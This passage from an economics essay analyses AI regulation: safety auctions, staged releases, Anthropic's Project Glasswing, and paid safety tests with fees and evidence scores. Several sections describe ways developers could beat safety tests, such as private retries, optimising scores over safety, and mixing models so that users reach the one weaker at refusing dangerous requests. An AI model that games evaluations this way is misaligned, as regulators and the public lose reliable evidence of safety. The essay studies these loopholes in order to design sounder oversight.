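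Bauer also finds that a self-interested insurer would not inspect at all. Inspection costs the insurer money and, if it charges the whole profession a common rate, also ends the overpayment it collects from skilled firms. He proposes a disclosure or documentation standard for inspections, so that firms can pay for good ones. A law that only required developers to buy insurance might therefore do little to reveal their risk.

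Bauer's paper is a preprint with invented parameter values, and its uninformed party is a client rather than a regulator. However, it describes the 2026 insurance market, in which some general liability policies now exclude generative AI and specialised AI policies have limits in the tens of millions. Policies of that size could cover many ordinary failures but not a catastrophe.

### A menu that developers may not use

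Even a well-designed menu may not lead firms to separate. Bauer gives an example in which half the firms are skilled and clients will pay 0.1 more for a firm they know is skilled. In the separating equilibrium, only skilled firms offer the certificate. In the pooling equilibrium, no firm offers it, and clients pay every firm an extra 0.05 because half of them are skilled.

| Situation | Skilled firm's payoff | Unskilled firm's payoff |
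| --- | --- | --- |
| Separating equilibrium | 0.049 | 0 |
| Copying the certificate in that equilibrium | – | −0.017 |
| Pooling equilibrium | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Offering a certificate in the pool, if clients then assume the firm is unskilled | 0.017 | −0.049 |

No firm gains by leaving either equilibrium, so both can exist under the same menu. Bauer makes no claim about which one firms will reach. The pooling equilibrium also passes the intuitive criterion, the test that ruled out bad equilibria in the base version of the signalling game. Even if clients took an unexpected certificate as proof of skill, the skilled firm would get 0.049, less than the 0.050 it already gets.

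The menu of release and repairs has no such second equilibrium, because its terms are fixed and nobody's beliefs affect the payoffs. Beliefs would matter if others reacted to the developer's choice. A developer that chooses repairs reveals that its model started with a 40% risk, and the regulator might then inspect its next model more often. With a penalty of 40, repairs save the developer 12 on average, so it would still choose them unless it expected the later consequences to cost more than 12. With a penalty of 15, repairs save it only 2, so it would release immediately to hide its risk if it expected even a modest amount of extra scrutiny.

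Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. It also affects Baron and Myerson's monopolist, which would lose its rent if the regulator used this year's honest report to set next year's price without a subsidy. A legislature could fix the terms for several years or forbid the regulator from using a developer's choice against it. That may be acceptable for prices, but it would be much harder to make a safety regulator ignore evidence that a company tends to build dangerous models, so developers may not believe a promise to ignore it.

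### An auction for safety

Under a fixed standard, developers have no reason to do more than it requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction that rewards developers for exceeding the standard.

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level, which costs *p* to reach.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on its model's safety. This spending is its bid, and it never gets the money back.
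3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and approves the rest.
4. It pairs the approved models at random and rewards the developer of the safer one in each pair, for instance with a tax credit or faster approval.

With only a minimum, every developer that enters spends exactly *p*. The reward changes this. Let *v* be the value of the reward to a developer, and let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a random rival values it less. In equilibrium, the developer bids

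*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*.

Developers that value the reward more bid more, so a developer with value *v* wins with probability *F*(*v*) and expects a reward of *vF*(*v*). The integral is the part of that expected reward the developer keeps, which is another information rent. It spends the rest on safety beyond the minimum.

In the paper's case of evenly distributed values, the highest possible total is 1 and meeting the minimum costs 0.5. A developer that values approval at 0.6 and the reward at 0.2 bids 0.555 and wins the reward about 55% of the time. Its expected net gain is 0.155, compared with 0.1 under the minimum alone. A developer that values approval at 0.48 and the reward at 0.16 would stay out of the market under the minimum alone, but in the auction it enters and expects a small gain.

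These numbers are approximate because the formula for this case counts every developer whose total value exceeds *p* as an entrant, although some of them would expect a loss and stay out. The basic reason to bid above the minimum does not depend on this.

In simulations in the paper's latest version, average bids are up to 20% higher and participation is up to 15% higher than with the minimum alone. The effect on participation nearly disappears when the minimum is very cheap, because everyone enters anyway, or very expensive, because hardly anyone does. Bornstein and colleagues describe the 20% as a gain in compliance, but their simulation measures spending. The gain in safety could be larger or smaller than 20%, since the theory assumes only that more spending makes a model safer.

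The paper's experiment with image classifiers shows that fairness can improve unevenly as the minority share of the training data rises. The classifiers were trained on faces and scored by how much their error rates differed between racial groups, with a lower score meaning a fairer model. Raising the minority share from 5% to 10% hardly changed the score, from 22.6 to 22.3, but raising it to 15% lowered the score to 19.0. Fairness in image classification is also far easier to measure than the chance that a frontier model will help someone build a weapon.

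The regulator sees only the safety score that the money has produced, not the bid itself. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator and the developer test on the same kind of data and that a single score can sum up a model's safety. The hidden information in their game is how much each developer values approval and the reward, so the auction doesn't solve the problem of the base example, in which the model's safety is hidden. If developers can improve the score more cheaply than they can improve safety, competition for the reward will encourage them to improve the score instead. Licences tied to test results depend on measurement in the same way.

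Bornstein and colleagues leave a realistic testing procedure to future work. They suggest that developers give the regulator access to the model or its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), with audits and legal threats to keep them honest. They cite the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has experts grade AI companies on safety, as evidence that scoring is feasible. But those grades cover things like a company's risk assessments and emergency preparation, and a company could score well on these while its model had an undiscovered danger. An auction is therefore more promising for properties that regulators can already test reliably, such as resistance to known attacks.

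## Staged release when developers and regulators disagree about risk

A developer can be wrong about its own model in good faith, and a menu of rules doesn't correct the mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues analyze a game in which the developer and regulator honestly disagree about risk. Neither knows how harmful the model is, and the developer's private information is its belief about the harm. They propose letting a limited number of people use the model first, then deciding on full release after seeing the results.

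### A trial release

The game has two periods and one developer, which has already built its model. In the first period, the developer can release the model to everyone or only to a limited group ("beta testing"). In the second, it can release the model to everyone or withdraw it. Each user may harm other people, for example through fraud or political polarisation. The developer is a monopolist and charges users everything the model is worth to them.

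A trial may teach nobody anything. If *μ* people take part, it produces information with probability

(*μ* / *κ*)^*α*,

where *κ* is the number of participants that makes information certain and *α* lies between 0 and 1. The first participants add the most to this probability, and a lower *α* makes small trials more informative. Both sides see whatever the trial shows.

Let *u* be the value of the model to a user, and *h* the expected harm from one more user to each person in a population of *N*. The developer suffers a share *χ* of the harm that an ordinary person suffers, where *χ* may be zero. Without regulation, it releases the model if *u* is at least *χh* by its own estimate. Society wants a release only if *u* is at least (*N* + *χ*)*h* by society's estimate. The two conditions differ because the developer ignores the harm to everyone else and because, by assumption, it is at least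 as optimistic as society. The gap widens if the model also harms its users in ways they overlook, since they will then pay too much for it.

Suppose a release is worth 5 per user in each period, and the model is either safe or causes harm of 20 per user. As in the base example, society thinks the model is safe with probability 0.6, so it expects harm of 0.4 × 20 = 8. The developer puts that probability at 0.85, so it expects harm of 0.15 × 20 = 3. Society's payoff includes the developer's revenue, as in the paper, and the approval threshold is again 0.75. By society's estimate, an immediate release loses 3 per user.

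### Why taxes on harm fail

Economists usually address harm to third parties with a tax equal to the harm. If the two sides held the same beliefs, a tax on realised harm would work perfectly in this game, because the developer would weigh the harm as society does. In the example, however, the developer expects to pay only 3 per user and to keep 2, so it releases the model to everyone. A higher rate would deter this developer, but deterring a more optimistic developer would take an even higher rate, and no tax on realised harm can deter a developer that is certain its model is harmless.

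The regulator could instead charge 8 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would then lose 3 on every user, so it would no longer want an immediate full release. It would still want a trial, but one that is too large.

To see this, suppose the chance of learning from a trial is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, so that a quarter of the population gives a 50% chance. An informative trial settles whether the model is safe, and both periods count equally. If a share *s* takes part, society can expect

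3√*s* − 3*s*

per potential user. The first term is the chance of learning multiplied by 0.6 × 5 = 3, the expected value of being able to release a safe model later. The second is the expected loss during the trial. Society does best when *s* is 25%. The developer also loses 3 on each participant because of the tax, but it puts the later gain at 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, so it would choose a trial of about 50%.

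Guerreiro and colleagues show that a surcharge on the trial can correct this, but the right surcharge depends on what the developer believes. If the regulator asked about those beliefs, the developer would claim to be as pessimistic as the regulator, since the surcharge would then be zero. A single rate for all developers could only be a compromise, because more optimistic developers would run larger trials at any given rate.

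### A limit on the number of users

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator either approves full release or requires a trial with a maximum number of participants. In the second, it approves the model or orders its withdrawal, depending on the results. Every developer in the game is optimistic enough to fill the trial, so they all behave alike and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs.

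| Policy | First period | Second period | Society's expected payoff per potential user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | Everyone | Everyone | −6 |
| Ban | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |
| Tax on realised harm | Everyone | Everyone, if the model proves safe | 0 |
| Tax in advance, no surcharge | 50% | Everyone, if the trial shows the model is safe | 0.62 |
| Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | 25% | Everyone, if the trial shows the model is safe | 0.75 |

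The limited trial is socially optimal given what society knows at the start. If society knew from the start which models were safe, its payoff would be 6. Making trials more informative would help far more than choosing their size better. If a tiny trial always revealed whether a model was safe, the payoff would be close to 3.

A crude enough tax can have the same effect as the limit. An appendix describes one that takes all the developer's revenue unless the developer sells exactly the right number of licences. The regulator also does not need to commit to the policy in advance, because it will want to follow the rule when the second period arrives. The policy still works when the developer could not pay for all the harm.

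Regulators already use trials of this kind, called *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products on limited groups under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have followed it, and also mention American and German programmes for self-driving cars. A sandbox carries out the two-stage policy only if firms must go through it before launching a product.

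### What the regulator must know and be able to undo

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's belief, but to choose the size of the trial, it must know what the model is worth to users, how likely it is to cause harm of various sizes, and how much a trial of a given size would reveal. It must also be able to count users and measure the harm they do. The authors point out that social harm is hard to quantify and to trace to a particular model, and they treat this as a reason to prefer rules before release to liability afterwards. But a regulator that can't trace harm to a model will also struggle to interpret the results of a trial.

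Guerreiro and colleagues assume that use produces evidence the developer can't hide, so their game leaves out a firm's reluctance to investigate. The trial also isn't meant to make developers reveal what they know. They think liability works well when developers know much more than the regulator but the two sides otherwise agree, and they favour trials when disagreement is large. Frontier AI probably involves both hidden knowledge and disagreement, but their game deals only with disagreement.

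Staged release also requires that the developer be able to withdraw the model. If the first release can't be reversed, the results come too late to use, and the regulator should approve models that it expects to do more good than harm and forbid the rest. In the example, it would forbid the model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers can best control how people use an AI system by offering it as a cloud service instead of distributing it. A developer can shut down a cloud service but can't recall downloaded copies. Even so, a shutdown can't undo some harms, such as the theft of data or the spread of dangerous instructions to users.

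### How the conclusion changed after 2023

Earlier versions of the paper were less favourable to official approval. In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that both sides had the same beliefs but that the developer also chose how novel to make its model. More novel models had less predictable harms. Under approval alone, the developer chose too much novelty because it gave too little weight to the harm that approved models would still do. Full liability corrected this. When liability was limited, combining it with mandatory testing came close to the optimum without requiring approval before release. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), a university summary of that version, warned that safety tests like clinical trials were unlikely to be enough by themselves.

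Guerreiro and colleagues added disagreement about risk in the September 2024 version of their paper. They still found that testing and approval did not guarantee an efficient result, because the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation. The two-stage policy reached the social optimum only in versions from March 2025 onward, which took the AI model as given.

So the stronger result comes partly from leaving out a decision that real developers make. A regulator can use a trial to decide what to do with a finished model, but the trial gives a developer little reason to build a safer one. The 2023 argument for combining trials with liability therefore still seems relevant to frontier AI. The 2026 version is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it contains no data on AI firms.

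### A head start for defenders

Early access can be useful even when everyone knows how dangerous a model is. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, analyses a game in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. If the bank gets access to the AI model first, it has time to make repairs before the attacker gets it. Liability for harm determines how hard the bank works during that time.

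Full liability can be worse than partial liability because it can make the attacker hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach costs 100. If the bank bears half of that loss, it spends 10 on repairs and the chance of a breach is 30%, so the total cost to society is 40. If it bears the whole loss, it spends 18. At the attacker's old pace, this would cut the chance of a breach to 16% and the total cost to 34. But the attacker realises that the flaws are disappearing and speeds up, so the chance falls only to 24%. The bank spends 8 more to prevent 6 of expected harm, and the total cost rises to 42.

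With a long enough head start, the bank can finish its repairs before the attacker begins. Full liability then lowers the cost to 34. This is better than half liability with no head start as long as the delay costs everyone else less than 6.

Gans finds that the optimal level of liability never falls as the window gets longer, and that full liability is optimal once the window is long enough. When wider access to the model is very valuable, a shorter window with partial liability can be better. Depending on these costs, the regulator should withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is the right choice in more cases, but the windows need not be longer. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small.

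Liability in this game falls on the defender, whereas the tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' game falls on the developer. The first period in their game gives the regulator information for its next decision, while in Gans's it reduces the harm that wider release would do, so a period long enough for one purpose may be too short for the other.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest real case is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the company declined to release the model publicly after internal tests showed that it could find hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort. Anthropic worked with the US government to give a small group of vetted companies access for defensive purposes, in a program called Project Glasswing. On 7 April, the Treasury secretary and the chair of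 the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five major banks on the model.

In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Kutler and Weldon (2026) list Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the launch partners. Capco's *Anthropic’s Glasswing signals a shorter cyber risk cycle for financial services* reports that Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed $100 million in usage credits.

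Guerreiro and colleagues see Glasswing as exactly the kind of trial their game describes. They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often doubted that a firm would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. The comparison is fair as far as the developer's decision goes. In the game, a developer limits its own release only if it expects to lose more than it gains from an immediate full release. Anthropic's decision suggests that it took the possible harm seriously and expected to bear some of it, perhaps through lost trust.

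But Glasswing could reveal little about how criminals would misuse the model, because Anthropic had selected the participants for their trustworthiness. If even a dangerous model had only a 2% chance of causing an incident among such users, a trial without incidents would raise the prior probability that the model is safe from 0.6 to just 0.605. The project could still show how many flaws the model finds in real software, how quickly the software's owners can repair them and how the model behaves in working networks.

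Glasswing makes more sense as a head start for defenders. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic and around fifty partners used the model to find more than 10,000 problems rated high or critical. According to Capco, Anthropic argued against a broader release because over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had identified were still unpatched and undisclosed. If the head start ends after the flaws are found but before they are fixed, attackers could gain the same tool while defenders still have a long list of open flaws.

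Anthropic also chose this arrangement itself. It could decide whom to admit, how long to wait and what to publish, and no regulator capped the number of users or had to approve the next stage. Its restraint did not bind its competitors. Capco reports that within a week OpenAI said it was expanding its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. If a rival releases an equally capable model to the public, defenders lose their head start whatever Anthropic does. A regulator could impose the same period of restricted access on every developer in its jurisdiction, though not on developers abroad. This may be the best argument for official rules in cases like Mythos.

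### Objections to official vetting

Any required trial takes time, and some safe models are never approved. In the example, half of all trials are uninformative. After an uninformative trial, the regulator still expects a release to do more harm than good, so it withdraws the model. Since 60% of models are safe, 30% of all models are safe but withdrawn. A second trial would let the regulator approve some of them, but the game has only two periods.

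Delay matters more when models soon become outdated. If the second period counts for half as much as the first, perhaps because a newer model will replace this one, the best trial covers about 6% of the population and has a 25% chance of producing any information. The expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.19, and a slow regulator could lose even that.

Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that the only way to deal with the risks is "to ship product and learn". A limited trial applies the same reasoning on a smaller scale. How quickly to release a model then depends on where information about its risks comes from. Guerreiro and colleagues cite two papers that differ on this. Gans (2024) finds that learning through use can justify faster adoption if it is reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that knowledge about disasters arrives with time whether or not anyone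 uses the technology, which favours waiting. Each view is plausible for different risks. Use may be the only way to learn how chatbots affect their users, while a laboratory can study a model's ability to design pathogens without releasing it.

A simpler objection is that trials cost money. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed costs of a trial and note that, with such costs, some models would be neither tested nor released. For a product with 10,000 potential users, a trial worth 0.75 per potential user isn't worth running if it costs more than 7,500. The usual reply is that their rule requires trials only when uncertainty about harm is high and allows other models to be released immediately. That helps only if the regulator can cheaply tell which models need a trial.

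Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which assumes that the regulator is right on average. If the developer's 0.85 were correct, the limited trial would yield about 2.6 per potential user, while immediate release with a tax on realised harm would yield 6.25. There is some reason to assume that developers are too optimistic, since people who expect a product to do great harm are less likely to build it. But the paper's main evidence is disagreement among prominent researchers, which doesn't show which side is wrong. I find the case for trials most convincing when the worst possible harm is very large or irreversible within the trial period, because a mistaken approval is then much worse than a mistaken delay. However, even a small trial may be too risky in such cases.

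Drug approval is an imperfect guide to vetting AI models, although supporters of vetting often compare the two. Drug trials grow in stages before a medicine reaches the market, and the approved drug remains the same compound. AI developers, however, update their models and users connect them to new tools, so a good trial result becomes weaker evidence of safety over time. People also look for ways around a model's safeguards, and they may find one after the trial has ended.

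A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patients who take it, so researchers can compare them with patients who don't. In this game, much of the harm falls on people who don't use the model, so comparing users with non-users would miss it. A trial with scattered participants may also be too small to show effects that appear only when millions of people use the same system.

Regulators can adapt their trials to some of these differences. The pilot programmes for self-driving cars take place in defined areas, where they also expose pedestrians and other drivers to the cars. A trial of an AI system could similarly cover a whole town or industry. Because models change, the regulator could make approval temporary and require a new trial after a major update. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that sandboxes with adjustable limits on use work well when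 the regulator is unsure how firms learn. The number of users could then rise in several steps as evidence accumulates. Each step would add cost and delay, and the regulator would need the power to reduce the number again.

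## Safety tests that unsafe developers choose not to take

A trial release produces evidence only after people have used the model. A paid test can separate developers with safe models from those with unsafe ones before anyone uses the models, if the unsafe developers expect to lose money by taking it. Even an inaccurate test can then work well, because developers don't submit the unsafe models it might wrongly pass.

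### An entry fee and a noisy test

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, studied this idea for drug companies that know whether their drug works and must pay for a trial before the regulator decides. The same reasoning applies to the base example. Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Approval earns the developer 10, and taking the test requires a non-refundable fee. An unsafe developer expects to earn 0.2 × 10 = 2 before the fee, so a fee of at least 2 keeps it out, assuming it stays away when it expects to break even. A safe developer expects 9, so it still gains 7 on average after a fee of 2. Any fee of at least 2 but less than 9 keeps unsafe developers out while safe ones still take the test.

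With the fee, society's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 per model, compared with 6 under full information, because some safe models fail the test by chance. If the test were free, unsafe developers would take it too. A pass would raise the probability that a model is safe to 0.87, so the regulator would approve every model that passed, and society's expected payoff would fall to 5.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 30 = 3. The fee therefore adds 2.4 per model without making the test more accurate.

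The fee deters unsafe developers only if the regulator commits to refusing models that fail the test. If only safe developers take the test, even a model that fails is safe, and the regulator would want to approve it. But if developers expected the regulator to do so, unsafe ones would pay the fee of 2 to get a guaranteed payoff of 10.

The regulator does not need to know how common unsafe models are, because the prior plays no part in setting the fee. It needs only

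false-pass rate ≤ fee / value of approval.

Bates and colleagues prove that a rule does best in the worst case exactly when unsafe applicants cannot profit under it. If nearly all potential applicants are unsafe, any rule that lets them profit attracts so many that society loses. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, had earlier derived the same ratio for drug approval, where the cost of the trial serves as the fee. He estimated it at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval.

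### Why valuable approvals need stricter tests

If approval earns 1,000 instead of 10, a fee of 2 deters unsafe developers only if their probability of passing the test is 0.002 or less. The regulator could instead keep the old test and charge 200. A safe developer would still pay this because it expects to earn 900. Since the fee is due before release, a developer can't escape it by going bankrupt later, as it could with a penalty. But the developer needs 200 in cash before it has sold anything, which favours large companies.

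A false-pass rate of 0.002 is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the rate is this low, a regulator would have to test about 1,500 models known to be unsafe and see none of them pass. The regulator can use statistical theory to calculate the error from the choice of questions, but not the chance that the test overlooks a danger.

Bates and colleagues applied the condition to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) approval rules. They calculated a company's expected gain from putting a placebo through trials that cost $50 million in total.

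| Rule | Chance that a placebo wins approval | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two trials must both succeed | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial must succeed at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials is enough | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

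The strictest rule deters cheating on ordinary drugs but not on the most profitable ones. Under the loosest rule, a placebo roughly breaks even at $1 billion and is very profitable above that. According to the paper, the loosest rule is more lenient than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. An AI developer whose model could earn billions is in a similar position to a company with one of the most profitable drugs (the right-hand columns), and it may be able to take a safety test for far less than $50 million.

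### Private retries

The loosest rule is profitable partly because it gives a placebo two chances. With more chances the problem grows quickly. If an unsafe developer can take the base example's test five times and report only its best result, it gets at least one pass with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

A single fee of 2 no longer deters an unsafe developer that can take the test five times, since it expects to earn 6.7. A safe model almost always passes at least once in five attempts, but an unsafe model also has more chances to pass. One reported pass therefore raises the probability that the model is safe only to 0.69, which is below the approval threshold of 0.75. A regulator that doesn't know about the other attempts would put the probability at 0.87 and approve the model.

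Charging the fee for every attempt solves the problem if the regulator can count the attempts. Each attempt costs 2 and is worth 2 to an unsafe developer, so it gains nothing by repeating the test. If a single fee covered all five attempts, the false-pass rate per attempt would have to fall to about 0.04. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* about studies that test several treatments at once. The regulator should divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests if the cost of the study is fixed, but no correction is needed if the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests. The costs of clinical trials fall between these two cases, and they calculate from published cost data that a 5% error rate for one test should fall to 3.2% for each of two tests and 2.6% for each of three.

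Their results assume that researchers register the study in advance and report all of it. A developer could evade the same requirement if the official questions are public or reused. It could train and test versions of its model in private until one passes, and pay the fee only then. The regulator therefore has to run the test itself, use new questions each time, and treat each modified version of a model as a new attempt.

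Another remedy is to allow unlimited attempts but count every result. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) analyses developers that pay once and can stop testing whenever they like. In the base example, the regulator could keep a running evidence score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 4.5, because a safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.2). Each failure divides the score by 8, because an unsafe model is eight times as likely to fail as a safe one. The regulator approves the model if the score ever reaches 5.

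Two passes in a row are enough to reach the required score of 5, but a developer that fails first then needs three. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe model has at most a one in five chance of reaching that score, however many tests it takes. Its developer can therefore expect at most 2 from approval, and the original fee still deters it. A safe model almost certainly reaches the score if its developer keeps testing, so here repetition helps only the developers that the regulator wants to attract. For an approval worth 1,000, the required score would be 500, or five passes in a row.

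The same calculation can support a staged release. Suppose a limited release is worth 4 to the developer and full release another 6. The regulator could permit limited release at a score of 4 and full release at a score of 6. An unsafe developer then expects to gain at most 4/4 + 6/6 = 2, so a single fee of 2 is enough for both stages. The bound holds only if the regulator knows the pass rates and the developer cannot discard bad results.

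### Licences in place of pass marks

The screening game of Singh and colleagues uses this approach to ask which safety standards a regulator could enforce at all. A developer's type is the whole probability distribution *P* of the evidence that its service would produce under test. The developer pays a fee *C* and chooses a licence *π* before the test. The licence sets the most it may earn after each possible result, from 0 up to a cap *R*. If E_P[*π*] stands for its average earnings, the two conditions from the first section are:

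- *Obedience*: E_P[*π*] ≤ *C* for every non-compliant *P* and every licence on the menu.
- *Feasibility*: for every compliant *P*, E_P[*π*] > *C* for at least one licence on the menu.

Suppose the standard is an accuracy above 0.6 and the test is a single question. The regulator charges 3 for the test and grants a licence worth 5 if the model answers correctly and nothing otherwise. A developer whose model has an accuracy of 0.5 expects to receive 2.5, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. A developer whose model has an accuracy of 0.9 expects 4.5 and enters. At an accuracy of exactly 0.6, the developer expects 3 and breaks even.

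A pass-or-fail test is a licence worth *R* after a pass and nothing after a failure, so its false-pass rate must be at most *C*/*R*, as before. Bates and colleagues show that in a simple case with one non-compliant type, a compliant developer would choose a pass-or-fail licence from among all obedient licences. Statisticians call the value of an obedient licence divided by the fee an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is non-compliant.

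### When perfect sorting is possible

Let 𝒫₀ be the set of all non-compliant distributions. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu satisfying both obedience and feasibility exists if and only if 𝒫₀ is closed and convex. Convexity is the earlier condition on random mixtures: if *P* and *Q* are in 𝒫₀, then so is every mixture

*λP* + (1 − *λ*)*Q*, for 0 ≤ *λ* ≤ 1.

Closed means that 𝒫₀ includes its boundary, so a developer exactly at the pass mark has to count as non-compliant. A closed and convex set of probability distributions is called a *credal set*.

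Convexity is necessary because a mixture earns only the average of what its parts would earn. It is also sufficient if the set is closed, because a flat boundary can then separate the whole set from any point outside it. So for each compliant developer, some way of scoring the evidence gives it a higher average than any non-compliant developer. The regulator rescales those scores so that the highest non-compliant average equals the fee, which leaves the compliant developer with a profit.

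Suppose the standard in the earlier checklist example covers two tasks and requires a score above 0.6 on each. One model scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.5 on the second, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9, so both fail. A developer that owns both can pick one at random for each question. Its service then averages (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7 on each task and meets the standard.

If a licence depends on the answer to one question drawn from either task, this service produces the same evidence as an honest developer's single model that scores 0.7 on both tasks. The regulator therefore cannot reject this service without also rejecting the honest developer.

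Checklists have this defect because a service that fails any one item fails the whole list. The non-compliant set is therefore a union of sets, one for each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. A score avoids the defect if a mixture of two services never scores higher than the better of the two. An average score meets this condition, but the lowest score across tasks does not, since two services that each have a lowest score of 0.5 can combine into one with a lowest score of 0.7.

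Whether the mixture is a loophole depends on the standard's purpose. A customer who uses it for either task gets the right answer 70% of the time, as the regulator required. But if the scores measure refusals of dangerous requests, a user can repeat a request until it reaches the weaker model.

Mixing is easy because developers already route requests among several models. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, point out that customers can't see this routing and may not notice when a provider substitutes a cheaper model. In the benchmark data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run.

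### What a stricter standard costs compliant developers

A regulator can restore obedience by treating every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant too, which expands the non-compliant set to its *convex hull*. Singh and colleagues note that the regulator then turns away compliant developers whose distributions fall inside the hull.

The licensing test can exclude almost all score combinations that meet the written standard. In the example with two tasks, a service could score 1.0 on one task and 0.6 on the other and still fail. Mixtures of such services cover every pair of scores that adds up to 1.6 or less. A developer must therefore average more than 0.8 to get a licence, although the written standard requires only more than 0.6 on each task. This excludes half of the compliant combinations. With five tasks, the required average rises to 0.92, and fewer than 1% of the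 compliant combinations remain.

The regulator could instead adopt a standard that is already convex, such as an average score above 0.6. This standard would admit the model that scores 0.9 and 0.5, so the regulator would give up its protection against weakness on a single task.

A longer test reduces the problem. Suppose the regulator asks 200 questions on each task and licenses any service that gets at least 65% right on both. A service that scores 0.7 on each would pass about 90% of the time, while no non-compliant service would pass more than about 9% of the time. A fee equal to a tenth of the licence's value would then keep out the non-compliant services and still attract the service that scores 0.7. But a service that scores just above 0.6 on both tasks would pass less than 1% of the time, so it would stay out even though it complies. Adding questions shrinks the range of compliant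 services that stay out, but no finite number eliminates it. The switching service would still get a licence, because it does score 0.7 on both tasks.

### The experiments

Singh and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small experiments in which they act as both regulator and developer. The first has three possible test outcomes and three prohibited distributions, each of which gives two outcomes a probability of 0.35 and the other 0.30. A developer that mixes the three distributions equally produces each outcome a third of the time. This developer received a licence from a regulator that tested the evidence against each prohibited distribution separately, but not from one that tested it against all their mixtures.

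The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another to do well on its worst group of images. They defined the non-compliant set as the first classifier and its mixtures with random guessing. The entry fee was 15 and the licence cap was 250. The regulator used 300 images to calibrate the test. The second classifier's licence then grew to the cap as evidence accumulated, while the first classifier never recovered its fee. Most of the difference came from unusual images, such as waterbirds on land. The regulator already had a copy of the non-compliant classifier, an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

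The third experiment tested a fairness standard that allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between the rates at which two groups received a favourable prediction. The simulated regulator needed only a score for each pair of predictions, not a list of unfair distributions. The rule excluded unfair services, as guaranteed, but it also excluded some fair ones because the score tends to overstate the gap. Developers with a true gap of 0.5 stayed out although they complied, and participation began at a gap of 0.45.

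In a separate simulation, the fee was 15% of the value of approval, and the test checked whether a simple statistical model used a forbidden attribute. Non-compliant developers entered once the false-pass rate rose above 15%. When the regulator made the test so strict that compliant models passed less than 15% of the time, compliant developers stayed out too. The best false-pass rate was therefore the highest one that still deterred non-compliant developers.

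### Developers that misjudge their chances

All these results assume that developers enter only when they expect a profit. The simulations assume this too, so they don't test it. Bates and colleagues show that deterrence still works when developers dislike risk, although that dislike may also keep out some good products. At a fee of 8 in the base example, a safe developer gains 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 8 with probability 0.1. The average gain of 1 may not persuade a small firm to take that risk.

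The opposite mistake, in which an unsafe developer takes the test, is more dangerous. A developer may do so at an expected loss because it overrates its model, or because approval brings benefits that the regulator has not counted. If approval is worth another 5 in investors' confidence, the fee needed to deter an unsafe developer rises from 2 to 3.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) comes closest to checking the theory against real data. In its game, companies differ in how effective they believe their products are, and they choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. Those with products worse than the existing ones choose the smallest trial allowed. A stricter test keeps more of these companies out but also discourages companies with good products. The regulator has no record of this loss because the discouraged companies never apply. Using public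 data on three categories of drugs, the paper finds that the customary 5% error rate fits median revenues well. This suggests that the 5% rule is reasonable if companies behave as the game assumes, but it is not evidence that they do.

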